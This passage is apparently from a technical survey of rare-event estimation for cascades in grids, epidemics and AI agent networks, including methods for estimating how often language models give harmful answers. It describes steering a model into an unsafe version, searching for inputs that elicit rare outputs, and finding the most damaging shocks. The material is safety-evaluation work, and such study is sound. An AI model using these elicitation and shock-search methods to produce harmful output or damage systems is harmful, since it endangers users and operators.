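Owen and colleagues tested the method on a model of the Polish power grid with 5,772 limits on the electrical phase difference between neighbouring nodes. From 10,000 samples, they estimated the probability of violating at least one limit as 3.7 × 10⁻²³, with a relative error of 0.24%. Plain simulation would need about 5 × 10²⁷ samples for the same accuracy. The problem is easier than it looks, because the largest single P_j (3.6 × 10⁻²³) and B (4.2 × 10⁻²³) already give the answer to within about 17% without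 any sampling.

The model stops at the first violation and does not follow a cascade. But Owen and colleagues show that the method also works for any event that can happen only if at least one of the listed events does. This includes a large cascade that can start only from a listed trigger. Suppose the probabilities of all the triggers add up to 1 in 10,000, and a large cascade follows in one case in a hundred. The probability of a large cascade is then about one in a million. By their variance bound, fewer than 10,000 runs are enough to estimate it with a relative error of 10%, compared with 100 million plain runs. The analyst has to know all the triggers and their probabilities, and search methods such as Random Chemistry can help find the triggers.

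### Splitting the event into likelier steps

Splitting requires no altered probabilities. The analyst chooses a progress score, such as the number of failed agents, and a series of levels that lead up to a large cascade. The probability of a large cascade is then a product:

p = P(reach level 1) · P(reach level 2 | level 1 reached) · …

If p is one in a million, six levels that each have a conditional probability of 1/10 are enough. The simulation then goes through these steps:

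1. Start n runs and continue each until it reaches level 1 or dies out. Save the full state of every run that reaches it.
2. Start n new runs from randomly chosen saved states, with fresh random numbers, and continue each until it reaches level 2 or dies out.
3. Repeat this up to the last level.
4. Multiply the fractions of runs that succeeded at each level.

If all the saved states at a level are about equally likely to lead to the next level, the squared relative error is roughly the sum of (1 − p_i)/(n·p_i) over the levels, where n is the number of runs per level and p_i is the fraction that succeed at level i. With six levels and p_i = 0.1, the sum is 54/n, so a relative error of 10% requires 5,400 runs per level, or 32,400 partial runs in total.

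This calculation depends heavily on the progress score. Suppose two runs of the branching process at m = 0.5 have each reached 50 failures. In the first run, only the latest failure can still cause others, so the expected number of further failures is 1. In the second, 20 failures can still cause others, so the expected number is 20. A score that counts failures gives both runs the same value. The ideal score is the probability that the run will become a large cascade from its current state, but like the zero-variance distribution, it requires already knowing what the simulation is meant to estimate.

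*Conditional-path Monte Carlo for rare stochastic dynamics on networks* (Barthel, Sun and Peng, 2026) gives a similar example from epidemics, where ten infected people in a dense part of the network are far more dangerous than ten scattered at its edge. The paper also describes two further problems. Runs can get stuck at a bottleneck between two levels, so that each level takes a long time to pass. And if only a few saved states can go further, most later runs descend from those few, so a thousand runs at the last level may contain little more information than a handful.

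### Changing whole histories

In *Rare-event sampling for stochastic dynamics in network systems using cluster updates*, Sun, Moody and Barthel (2026) propose a method that starts with one complete history containing a large outbreak and repeatedly changes it into another such history. This avoids having to build up large outbreaks step by step.

An epidemic model in which people can be infected, recover and be infected again illustrates this. The computer marks every infection and recovery in the history, and adds random marks at times when one could have happened but did not. The marks divide each person's timeline into segments. Rules at the marks join some segments into clusters, so that the computer can switch a whole cluster between infected and healthy without producing an impossible history.

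It then chooses new states for all the free clusters at once, which can change large parts of the outbreak. It first counts the combinations of cluster states that still give exactly one initial case and enough infected people at the end, then draws only from those, so it never has to discard a history.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on a simulated kinship network of 8,623 people. They counted an outbreak as large if at least 1,200 people were infected at the end. The average course of these large outbreaks agreed well with plain simulation. They attribute the small differences partly to the limited number of samples and partly to shortcuts in how they enforced the conditions. Large outbreaks tended to start with unusually central people, but a much broader group was at high risk of infection.

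Such outbreaks have a probability of about one in a thousand in this test. Plain simulation can still handle events that rare, so the comparison does not cover the rarest events. Drawing only histories with large outbreaks shows how they happen but not how often. To estimate their probability, an analyst could measure the share of outbreaks above one size that also exceed a larger size, and multiply these shares over successively larger sizes, as in splitting.

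### Estimates that look precise but are wrong

Importance sampling can fail because a few runs carry nearly all the weight. For example, an analyst might simulate the hundred independent agents 10,000 times with a failure rate of 30%. Events with 10 or 11 failures account for 99% of the true probability of at least 10 failures, but runs with so few are very rare at the simulated rate. In about five out of six such simulations, none of the 10,000 runs has fewer than 13 failures, and the estimate is then usually hundreds or thousands of times too low. The simulation still seems to work very well, because almost every run contains at least 10 failures.

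This problem usually leaves traces. A common diagnostic is the effective number of runs,

(Σw)² / Σw², summed over the runs with a large cascade.

The effective sample size equals the number of runs that contain a large event if all their weights are equal, and is close to 1 if one run has nearly all the weight. In the example with a rate of 30%, nearly all of the 10,000 runs contain a large event, but the effective sample size is typically only a handful. Barthel and colleagues warn that the weights become more uneven as the network grows or the simulated period gets longer.

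The diagnostic cannot detect a type of failure that never appears in the runs. Suppose 50 of the hundred agents depend on a shared component that fails on 1 day in 10,000, as in the earlier example, so the true probability of at least 10 failures is about 1 in 10,000. The model includes the component, but the analyst raises only the agents' own failure rates, to 10%. There is a 90% chance that the component never fails in 1,000 runs, in which case the estimate is about 7 × 10⁻⁸, some 1,400 times too low. Yet the reported relative error is only about 7%, and the effective number of runs, about 155, looks adequate.

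Even if the component does fail in one run, the estimate usually remains far too low. The simulation uses a failure rate of 10% for the other 50 agents, so about 5 of them also fail in such a run. Those failures reduce the run's weight to about 0.0007, but it would have to be around 0.1 to correct the estimate.

Another common check is whether the weights of all runs, with or without a large event, average 1. It cannot detect the missing days here because they make up only 0.01% of the total probability. Leaving them out would lower the average to 0.9999, a drop far smaller than the chance variation in the average.

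Splitting can miss the same failure. If the progress score is the number of failed agents, the component's failure raises it from near zero to 50 in one step. There is no intermediate level from which to copy promising runs, so the simulation can produce that failure only by chance.

Owen and colleagues found a similar error in a rival method, which picks random directions in the space of inputs and calculates how far along each one a failure lies. The method was almost perfectly accurate on problems with two inputs. On 200 problems with 20 to 500 inputs, where few directions lead to a nearby failure, its estimates were usually below the probability of the single most likely failure, which is a known lower limit on the true value. One estimate was below this limit by a factor of more than 10³⁰. The error could be detected only by comparing the estimates with the limit.

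A reported standard error of zero can also be harmless. In a model of the European grid, all 10,000 of Owen and colleagues' samples contained exactly one violation, so all the weights were equal and the standard error was zero. By the rule of three, up to 0.03% of cases could still contain two violations. The true probability would then be only about 0.015% below the estimate, which equals the upper limit B when no sample contains more than one violation.

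Analysts can reduce the risk of missing a failure by drawing some of the runs from the original model. If a tenth of the runs come from it and the weights account for the mixture, no weight can exceed 10. However, it still takes an average of 10,000 runs from the original model to produce one failure of the component. A more effective method is to force the component to fail in a separate set of runs and multiply the result by its failure probability, 1 in 10,000. Analysts can do this for any component in the model, but not for one that the model omits.

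### Applying the methods to AI agents

The studies described here cover power grids, epidemics, load-sharing networks and physical systems such as tsunamis, but not cascades among AI agents. The easiest way to apply their methods to such cascades would be to simulate a simple model of the agents, such as the adoption model of Xie and colleagues. The simulation would raise the adoption probability β and weight each successful or failed attempt to pass on an error, without calling a language model. The resulting estimate would carry all the uncertainty in β and depend on the assumption that attempts are independent.

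Simulating the agents themselves is harder. If the analyst changes their prompts to make errors more common, computing the weight requires the probability of every output under both the original and the changed prompt. Many providers do not supply these probabilities. Where they are available, the weight is the product of the ratios between the two probabilities for each token, the short piece of text that a model produces at each step. Suppose the logarithm of this ratio has a standard deviation of 0.1 and varies independently from token to token. The weights typically vary by a factor of more than 20 over 1,000 tokens, and by a factor of more than 10¹³ over the 100,000 tokens that a hundred agents might write. A few runs would dominate the estimate. The same difficulty arises in estimating the probability of rare outputs from a single model.

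The analyst can more safely alter only the triggers, for example by starting every run with a failed component or a false message whose probability is known. The agents then behave as they normally would, and the weight depends only on the trigger. This helps if triggers are rare and large cascades follow them fairly often. If large cascades are rare even after a trigger, the analyst can add splitting.

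Splitting requires a way to save the complete state of the network, including messages, files and each agent's memory, and to continue from it several times with fresh randomness, but it does not require the probabilities of the agents' outputs. This can be done in a simulated environment but not in a real one, because nobody can copy the state of an outside website or take back an email. If each of a hundred agents made one call per run, the 32,400 partial runs in the six-level example would take about 3 million model calls, compared with 10 billion for plain simulation. The progress score might be the number of agents that rely on a false claim, but this count does not show whether one of them is a hub that all the other agents read.

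## Estimating very rare failures of a single language model

A cascade among AI agents can start with one bad output, or trigger, from one language model. The expected number of large cascades per day that start this way is the number of outputs per day, times the probability that an output is a trigger, times the probability that a trigger leads to a large cascade. Simulating the network can provide an estimate of the last probability, but estimating the probability of a trigger requires studying the model itself.

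Even a tiny trigger probability matters when companies run these models at large scale. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. If one response in a billion were a trigger, ChatGPT would produce an average of 2.5 triggers a day, with a 92% chance of at least one each day. If one trigger in a thousand then led to a large cascade, there would be a large cascade about every 400 days. By the rule of three, showing that the trigger probability is below one in a billion would take three billion test responses with no triggers.

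### A model, its inputs and a yes-or-no property

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, gave the problem a precise form. They take a distribution D of inputs, a model M, and a property C that each output either has or lacks, and ask for

P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D,

when this probability is too small to measure by plain sampling.

They studied a very simple case, in which a small model reads a short random text and predicts the next token. The model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and outputs the token with the highest score, so all the randomness comes from the input. Property C is that the output is a particular target token.

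Wu and Hilton used three models, with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters or English words. They drew each input token independently. To get reference probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs from each distribution, then picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could call the model only 2¹⁶ (65,536) times, which is usually too few for plain sampling to produce the target even once.

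Two of their methods search for inputs that produce the target, using importance sampling. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) alters each position in the text separately. It uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token at that position would raise the target's logit, and makes the helpful tokens more likely. This misses combinations, for example if the logit is high only when the last two tokens are the same. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole text at once and samples inputs with probability proportional to

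p(x) · e^(M_t(x)/T),

where p(x) is the input's original probability, M_t(x) is the target's logit, and T controls how strongly the method favours high logits. Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, so the method takes a random walk that replaces one token at a time.

The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes before producing an output. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) runs the model on n ordinary inputs and splits each final activation into two parts that are uncorrelated across the inputs. It then combines every first part with every second part to make n² artificial activations, and counts how many would produce the target.

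Suppose the target appears only when both parts are extreme, and that among 65,536 inputs the first part is extreme in three and the second in five others. Plain sampling then estimates a probability of zero. QLD combines each input's first part with every input's second part and finds 3 · 5 = 15 hits among 4.3 billion combinations, an estimate of 3.5 × 10⁻⁹. This estimate is reliable only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent. The remaining method, a simple baseline, fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

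Both versions of importance sampling, ITGIS and MHIS, beat QLD, which beat the normal fit. ITGIS did better than MHIS on smaller models but worse on larger ones. Wu and Hilton attribute this to larger models responding more to combinations of tokens.

They remain interested in extrapolation because searching for an input that produces a given output can be hopeless even when the output's probability is easy to estimate. Their example is a model that computes a SHA-256 hash, a scrambled code used in cryptography, from its input. Finding an input that gives a chosen hash is infeasible, but treating the hash as random gives its probability.

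### How to score an estimate of zero

The ranking of the methods depends on how one scores their errors. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

where p is the true probability and q the estimate. It depends only on the ratio of the two, so a tenfold error costs the same at 10⁻⁹ as at 10⁻⁵. But an estimate of zero makes the loss infinite, and several of the methods often return zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula, aq^c + b, and fitted its parameters to targets with known probabilities. An analyst facing a real rare event has no such targets to fit.

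In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) propose a loss that needs no adjustment, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss:

∫ (t − p) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from p to q.

The small number ε keeps the loss finite at q = 0, and α sets how much more an underestimate costs than an overestimate. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula gives the Itakura–Saito loss. With α = 1.5, errors in either direction cost about the same. Parulekar and Liu multiply the result by p^(α − 2), so that rarer targets carry about the same weight as more common ones. For a true probability of one in a billion and the ε they used with α = 1.5, the losses are:

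| Estimate | Itakura–Saito loss | New loss, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times too high | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Ten times too low | 6.7 | 2.9 |
| Zero | infinite | 30 |

Both losses are proper scoring rules, so an analyst who is unsure of the true probability minimises the expected loss by reporting the average of the possible values, weighted by how likely they think each one is.

Parulekar and Liu also developed a splitting method that works on activations instead of text. It fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the activations that ordinary inputs produce, then draws artificial activations from that distribution. The progress score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, so the target has the highest logit once the score reaches zero. At each level, the method keeps the activations with the highest scores, copies them, and moves the copies by random steps that keep their scores at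 or above the level.

They tested the splitting method on Wu and Hilton's models and input distributions. With α = 1.5, it beat ITGIS, MHIS and QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With α = 2, QLD beat the splitting method, because QLD tends to overestimate and this setting penalizes overestimates lightly. The importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest targets, so the adjustment based on known probabilities probably contributed to their success in 2024.

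An operator therefore has to decide whether an overestimate or an underestimate is worse before choosing a method. If the output could trigger a ruinous cascade, an underestimate is probably worse, which favours QLD. But QLD overestimates most for the rarest events, which could cause many false alarms.

The splitting method can be wrong because the fitted distribution may have the wrong tail, and because some of the artificial activations may not correspond to any possible text. The reference values are also uncertain. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, Wu and Hilton's 4.3 billion runs contain only about four hits, which gives a relative error of 48%. Parulekar and Liu find that the estimators' own errors vary far more than this from one target to another.

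### From single tokens to whole responses

Wu and Hilton point out that an operator could filter out a single dangerous token, and that the failures people worry about involve long outputs or actions in the outside world. Later studies estimate the probability that a whole response is harmful. They fix the prompt, so the randomness comes from how the model picks each token.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

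To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, they make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed vector to its activations, then reweight its answers to correct for the change. To keep the weights from becoming too uneven over long texts, they use the unsafe version only for the opening tokens and the original model for the rest. The later tokens then have the same probability under both distributions, so they cancel out of the weight. The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴.

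Liu and colleagues estimate rare failures without altering the model, using a weighted-ensemble method related to splitting. The method generates many responses in parallel and pauses at checkpoints to sort the partial responses into groups. It then copies or removes responses so that each group has about the same number, while preserving each group's total weight. Suppose 10 of 1,000 equally weighted partial responses look dangerous, giving them a total weight of 0.01. The method replaces them with 500 copies of weight 0.00002 each, and thins the other 990 to 500 with a weight of 0.00198 each. At the end, it adds up the weights of the harmful responses to estimate their probability. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the responses are grouped, but poor grouping makes it less precise.

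As with splitting, the ideal way to rank partial responses requires already knowing the answer. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) also describes this problem. Instead of using that ideal ranking, Liu and colleagues group early partial responses by the model's internal representations and later ones by the score of the classifier that defines harm.

Liu and colleagues tested their method on TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, and estimated how often it turns an opening about an old cabinet into a toxic story. They ran each method 40 times, using 14,336 samples for each estimate. The baselines were Angell and colleagues' method and twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which learns to steer the model towards toxic stories. The last column shows how many plain samples one sample of each method is worth. Liu and colleagues report this value for their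 own method, and the baselines' values follow from the same formula.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation of one estimate | Worth in plain samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble, best version | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 |
| Weighted ensemble, classifier score only | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.79 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.4 |
| Angell and colleagues | 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.72 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.6 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.31 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.5 |

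About a million plain samples produced 13 toxic stories, which gives a reference probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ with a relative error of about 28%. Small differences between the average estimates therefore mean little. The best version only halves the number of samples needed, and a single estimate is still typically off by more than the probability being estimated. Angell and colleagues' method did worse than plain sampling here, although it beat plain sampling in their own tests on larger models.

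Liu and colleagues also tested harmful requests on larger models, with 1,024 samples per estimate. On three kinds of request to Llama-3.1-8B, the weighted ensemble's average estimates differed from the reference values by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues' method. But these events were not very rare, with probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%. For the disinformation request, which had a probability of 2.6%, 1,024 plain samples would include about 26 harmful answers, already enough for a relative error of about 20%.

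The weighted-ensemble versions have a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes after the test. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold for another story and reused the old samples. At the lowest threshold, the weighted-ensemble estimates were off by 1% to 14%. The two baseline estimates were about 60% too low because the baselines had concentrated their samples on the original event.

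### Forecasting from the riskiest inputs

Users send a deployed model many different prompts, and a few of these may account for most of the risk. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the riskiest prompts in a small test to forecast the riskiest ones in a larger deployment. They define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Let Q(n) be the level that only one prompt in n reaches. Extreme-value theory, which studies the largest values in a sample, suggests that for large n

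−ln Q(n) = c · n^(−k).

Jones and colleagues fit c and k to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, so it should shrink by a third again each time the prompts get ten times rarer. The forecast minimum is then 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest 1 in 100,000.

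They tested this on Claude models with prompts asking for instructions on making dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten (a factor of 50), so some forecasts must have been far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the prompts.

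The chance of at least one failure in a deployment also depends on all the less risky prompts. If the i-th prompt has elicitation probability p_i, this chance is

1 − Π (1 − p_i).

The chance of at least one failure can be high even if no single prompt is likely to cause one. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

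In most tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling. Angell and colleagues show that their estimates for whole responses also work in the same kind of forecast. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of about a thousand, whereas going from 1,000 test prompts to ChatGPT's daily traffic would take a factor of 2.5 million. They expect the method to extend that far but have not tested it.

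### When the inputs come from other agents

All these estimates depend on assumptions about the inputs. Jones and colleagues draw the test and deployment prompts from the same distribution. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no intent to attack the model, can change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. In a network of agents, each agent's inputs also change as the agents it reads from begin to fail.

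Suppose an agent fails with probability 10⁻³ on messages that contain a convincing false claim and 10⁻⁹ on all others. If one message in a million contains such a claim, the overall failure probability is

10⁻⁶ · 10⁻³ + 10⁻⁹ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁹.

During a cascade, half of the messages might contain one. The failure probability is then about 5 × 10⁻⁴, or 250,000 times higher, although the agent has not changed.

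Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input some probability. If no input is more than c times as likely in deployment as in the test, the failure probability in deployment is at most c times the failure probability in the test. In the example, c is 500,000, which limits the failure probability in deployment to 10⁻³. This is one reason to estimate probabilities as small as 10⁻⁹. But analysts can only include inputs they think of, and they could easily have left out the unplanned messages between OpenAI's agents.

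The same problem arises when an analyst multiplies failure probabilities. Suppose agent A writes a report and agent B acts on it, and a cascade starts only if both fail. Separate tests on ordinary inputs correctly show that each fails on one task in a million. Multiplying gives 10⁻¹², or one joint failure every 1,000 days at a billion tasks a day. But when A fails, B receives a misleading report, and suppose B then fails 20% of the time. The true probability is

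P(A fails) · P(B fails | A fails) = 10⁻⁶ · 0.2 = 2 × 10⁻⁷,

or 200 joint failures a day. B's own failure rate can still be one in a million, because the joint failures make up only a fifth of it.

To estimate the second factor, the analyst must test B on reports from A's failures. Importance sampling and the weighted ensemble both produce such failures, along with weights for how common each one is. If the weights were equal, reports from 400 failures would be enough to estimate the 20% to within a tenth of its value. The analyst would run this test only after learning that B reads A's reports.

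## Searching for failure paths and turning them into a probability

A failure path is a minimal set of initial failures that together produce a large cascade, so preventing any one of them prevents the cascade. For example, two outages might be harmless separately but halt 500 agents when they coincide. An operator who knows about this path can add a backup without knowing how likely the two outages are to coincide. But estimating the risk of a large cascade requires the combined probability of all failure paths, including those nobody has found.

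A single failure path gives a lower bound on the probability of a large cascade, but only if the analyst knows the path's probability. Suppose a large cascade follows whenever a package repository and a login service fail on the same day. If they fail together on 1 day in 100,000, large cascades happen at least that often. If the analyst knows only that each fails on 1 day in 1,000, the lower bound is zero, because the two might never fail on the same day.

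*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) treats finding a failure and estimating its probability as separate problems with different solutions. The fastest way to find one failure is to test the most dangerous starting situation repeatedly. But repeating that test gives no information about the other situations, which may account for most of the risk.

### Reducing a large failure to a minimal one

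Random Chemistry is a search method that finds failure paths by starting with far too many failures and removing most of them. Rezaei and colleagues used it on a model of the Polish power grid with 2,896 branches (transmission lines and transformers). They counted a blackout as large if it cut off at least 5% of the total load, and they set up the grid so that no single outage could cause one. The search works as follows:

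1. Disable 80 random branches at once and simulate the result. Repeat with new sets until one causes a large blackout.
2. Test random subsets of 40 of these branches until one still causes a large blackout.
3. Continue in the same way with subsets of 20, 14, 10, 7 and 5. If 20 tries at any size fail, start again with a new set of 80.
4. Test all pairs among the last five branches, then all triples, and so on. Stop at the first set that causes a large blackout.

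The result is minimal because the search has already tested every smaller subset. Repeating the whole procedure builds up a collection of paths.

Starting with a large set of branches saves simulations because the set contains many combinations. Only 540 of the grid's 4.2 million pairs cause a large blackout, so finding one by testing random pairs would take about 7,800 simulations. A random set of 80 branches contains 3,160 pairs and 82,160 triples. On average, 0.4 of those pairs are dangerous. If the grid has about 64,000 dangerous triples, as Rezaei and colleagues estimate, the set also contains an average of 1.3 of them. A random half of the set keeps a given pair with probability 25% and a given triple with probability 12%, so 20 tries are usually enough to find a half that keeps the dangerous combination intact. Random Chemistry needed about 47 simulations per path, including failed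 runs.

### Adding up the paths

Take five components that each fail on 1% of days, independently of one another. Components 1, 2 and 3 form a failure path, and the resulting cascade costs $1 million. On a day when these three fail, components 4 and 5 may both work, one of them may fail, or both may fail. The probabilities of these possibilities add up to 1. If the extra failures don't change the cost, the path's contribution to the expected loss is therefore

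$1 million · 0.01³ = $1 per day.

A large network has many paths, and the search finds only some of them. For paths with k components, Rezaei and colleagues estimate the risk as

R_k ≈ (M_k / F_k) · Σ S(d) · Π p_i.

The sum covers the F_k distinct paths found, S(d) is the loss from path d, and the product multiplies the failure probabilities p_i of its components. M_k is the estimated total number of paths of that size. If a search has found 40 paths that each add $1 per day to the risk and the estimated total is 50 paths, the risk is $50 per day. Replacing every loss S(d) with 1 gives an approximate tail probability instead.

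The formula counts some events twice. If components 1 and 2 form one path and components 1 and 3 form another, a day when all three fail is counted in both terms. On the Polish grid, only 1.4% of the triples that contain a dangerous pair contain more than one such pair. Assuming that extra failures don't change the loss raised the overall risk estimate by about 0.6%. Both errors could be larger in other networks, such as the banking model of Berman and colleagues, where a larger shock can do less damage.

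Rezaei and colleagues compared the method with plain simulation. They measured risk as the average power that large blackouts leave undelivered, in kilowatts:

| | Plain simulation | Random Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| 95% interval after 1 million simulations | 44.5 to 62.8 kW | 50.07 to 50.36 kW |
| 95% interval after 20 million simulations | 48.3 to 52.3 kW | 50.46 to 50.49 kW |
| Dangerous pairs found | 440 | 540 |
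| Minimal dangerous triples found | 41 | 38,212 |

Random Chemistry was at least 100 times faster on both this grid and a smaller one. An exhaustive search confirmed that Random Chemistry had found all 540 dangerous pairs.

However, its intervals are too narrow. The interval after 1 million simulations does not overlap with the one after 20 million. Rezaei and colleagues attribute the shift to a better estimate of the number of triples, so the earlier interval evidently did not account for the error in that estimate. The shift is harmless here because pairs account for 99.2% of the risk. Twice as many dangerous triples as estimated would raise the total risk by only about 1%. The close agreement with plain simulation is therefore good evidence for the sum over known paths, but little evidence for the estimate of unknown ones.

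A list of paths also shows where repairs would help most. Halving the failure probabilities of three branches reduced the estimated risk by 33%. Rezaei and colleagues did not have failure rates for the real Polish branches, so they assigned rates at random. The result therefore illustrates the method but does not identify which real lines to repair.

### Estimating the number of unseen paths

Analysts can estimate M, the total number of paths, from how often the search finds duplicates. Early in a search almost every path is new, but later the search keeps finding the same ones. If it is equally likely to find any path and has already found F of them, the next one is new with probability (M − F)/M. For example, if an analyst has found 400 paths and one in five further results is new, the estimate of M is 500.

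Rezaei and colleagues compare this to drawing numbered balls from a jar and putting each one back. With N balls in the jar, i draws produce on average

N · [1 − (1 − 1/N)^i]

different numbers. The actual search results did not follow this curve closely, so they fitted a more flexible one with four parameters. For pairs it gave 540, the correct number. For triples it gave about 64,000, which nobody has checked exhaustively, since that would mean testing about 4 billion triples.

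The simple curve fit poorly because Random Chemistry does not reach all paths equally often. Clarfeld, Hines and colleagues (2019) found this in *Risk of Cascading Blackouts Given Correlated Component Outages*, using an artificial grid of 12,706 branches laid out across the western United States. Some pairs of branches belong to many dangerous triples. For the 20 most common pairs, they tested every triple that contained the pair. The more often a pair had appeared in the search results, the smaller the share of its dangerous triples the search had found.

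This can greatly distort the estimate. Suppose there are 1,000 paths, but 100 easy ones account for 90% of the search results. After 1,000 results, the analyst has seen nearly all the easy paths and about 95 of the others, or about 195 in total. The jar formula gives a total of only about 196, because under that formula, so many duplicates mean the search is almost complete.

Clarfeld and colleagues instead used Chao's method, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations when some animals are harder to catch than others. It looks at the rarest results:

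M ≈ F + n₁² / (2n₂),

where n₁ is the number of paths found exactly once and n₂ the number found exactly twice. In the invented example, n₁ is about 90 and n₂ about 5.5, which gives an estimate of roughly 930. That is much closer to 1,000. But now add 10,000 more paths, each with a probability of one in 100 million of being the next result. There is a 90% chance that none of them appears in the 1,000 results, and the estimate stays near 930 although the true number is 11,000. Chao's method gives only a lower bound.

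For an upper bound, Clarfeld and colleagues took the pair that appeared most often in the triples found and calculated what share of the dangerous triples containing that pair the search had found. They assumed the search had found the same share of all dangerous triples. If the search under-samples common pairs, this assumption overestimates the total. The lower and upper bounds were 200,000 and 290,000 triples, and they moved closer together as the search continued. The upper bound depends on the pattern seen in 20 common pairs, so it could fail if the search also misses a large group of triples made up of rarely seen pairs.

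The risk estimate can be wrong even if the count of paths is correct, because multiplying by M/F assumes that the missing paths are, on average, as probable and as damaging as the ones found. Suppose the search has found 50 paths, each with a probability of 1 in a million, for a total of 1 in 20,000. A single missed path with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would be twice as likely as all 50 together.

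### Correlated initial failures

The product of the p_i assumes that the initial failures are independent, but storms, earthquakes and attacks can disable several nearby lines at once. To include this, Clarfeld and colleagues gave each branch a normally distributed strength and assumed that the branch fails when its strength drops below zero. Each branch keeps its own failure probability, but the strengths of branches i and j have the correlation

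ρ_ij = ρ₀ · e^(−d_ij/L),

where d_ij is the distance between them, ρ₀ is the correlation at distance zero, and L sets how quickly the correlation fades.

Small correlations between branches' strengths have large effects because failures are so rare. Each branch in their model is out of service about 0.01% of the time. If two branches have independent strengths, both are out about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ of the time. If their strengths have a correlation of 0.15, both are out about 8 times as often. With the same correlation between each pair of three branches, all three are out about 240 times as often as they would be if their strengths were independent. Yet the correlation between two branches' failures is still only about 0.0007, which an analyst could hardly detect in outage records.

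On the Polish grid, the weakest correlation tested (ρ₀ = 0.05 and L = 100 km) raised the risk to 1.5 times its value under independence, and the strongest (ρ₀ = 0.15 and L = 300 km) raised it to 5.8 times. On the western United States grid, the weakest raised it to about 1.3 times and the strongest to 4.3–4.6 times. The share of risk from triples rose from under 1% to about 9% on the Polish grid, and from 3–5% to 16–24% on the western United States grid. Uncertainty about the number of triples therefore matters much more when failures are correlated.

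Clarfeld and colleagues chose example correlations instead of estimating them from data. They also had to invent a map of the Polish grid because the true locations are not public. For AI agents, distance in kilometres would have to be replaced by another measure, such as how many models, data sources or cloud services two components share.

### Greedy search for damaging shocks

An analyst may want to find the most damaging shock of a given size rather than collect many small paths. This is NP-hard in general, but Klages-Mundt and Minca show that it becomes easier to approximate if the failure thresholds are random and the aim is to maximise the expected number of failures. A greedy search then starts with no failures and repeatedly adds the component whose failure most increases the expected size of the cascade.

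Randomness in how many failures an agent can tolerate helps a greedy search. If an agent fails only when all three of its data sources have failed, disabling one source has no effect, so the search has nothing to guide it toward disabling all three. If the share of failed sources that the agent can tolerate is instead equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, each failed source adds one third to the agent's failure probability, and the search can measure progress from the first step.

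The guarantee depends on diminishing returns, a property called submodularity: adding a component to a larger set of failures never increases the expected damage by more than adding it to a smaller one. Suppose the best choice of k components causes B expected failures. At any stage, adding all k of them would close the gap between the current damage and B. With diminishing returns, at least one of them must close 1/k of the gap by itself, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most

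(1 − 1/k)^k · B ≤ B/e.

The greedy search therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible expected damage. If the three most damaging components together cause 90 expected failures, the search reaches at least 30 after one step, 50 after two and 63 after three. Klages-Mundt and Minca state the guarantee as 1 − 1/e − ε, where ε is a small loss in accuracy.

They assume that the thresholds are independent and have distributions that give each component's failure probability diminishing returns. They also assume that nothing fails before the shock and that the measure of damage has diminishing returns, as a simple count of failures does.

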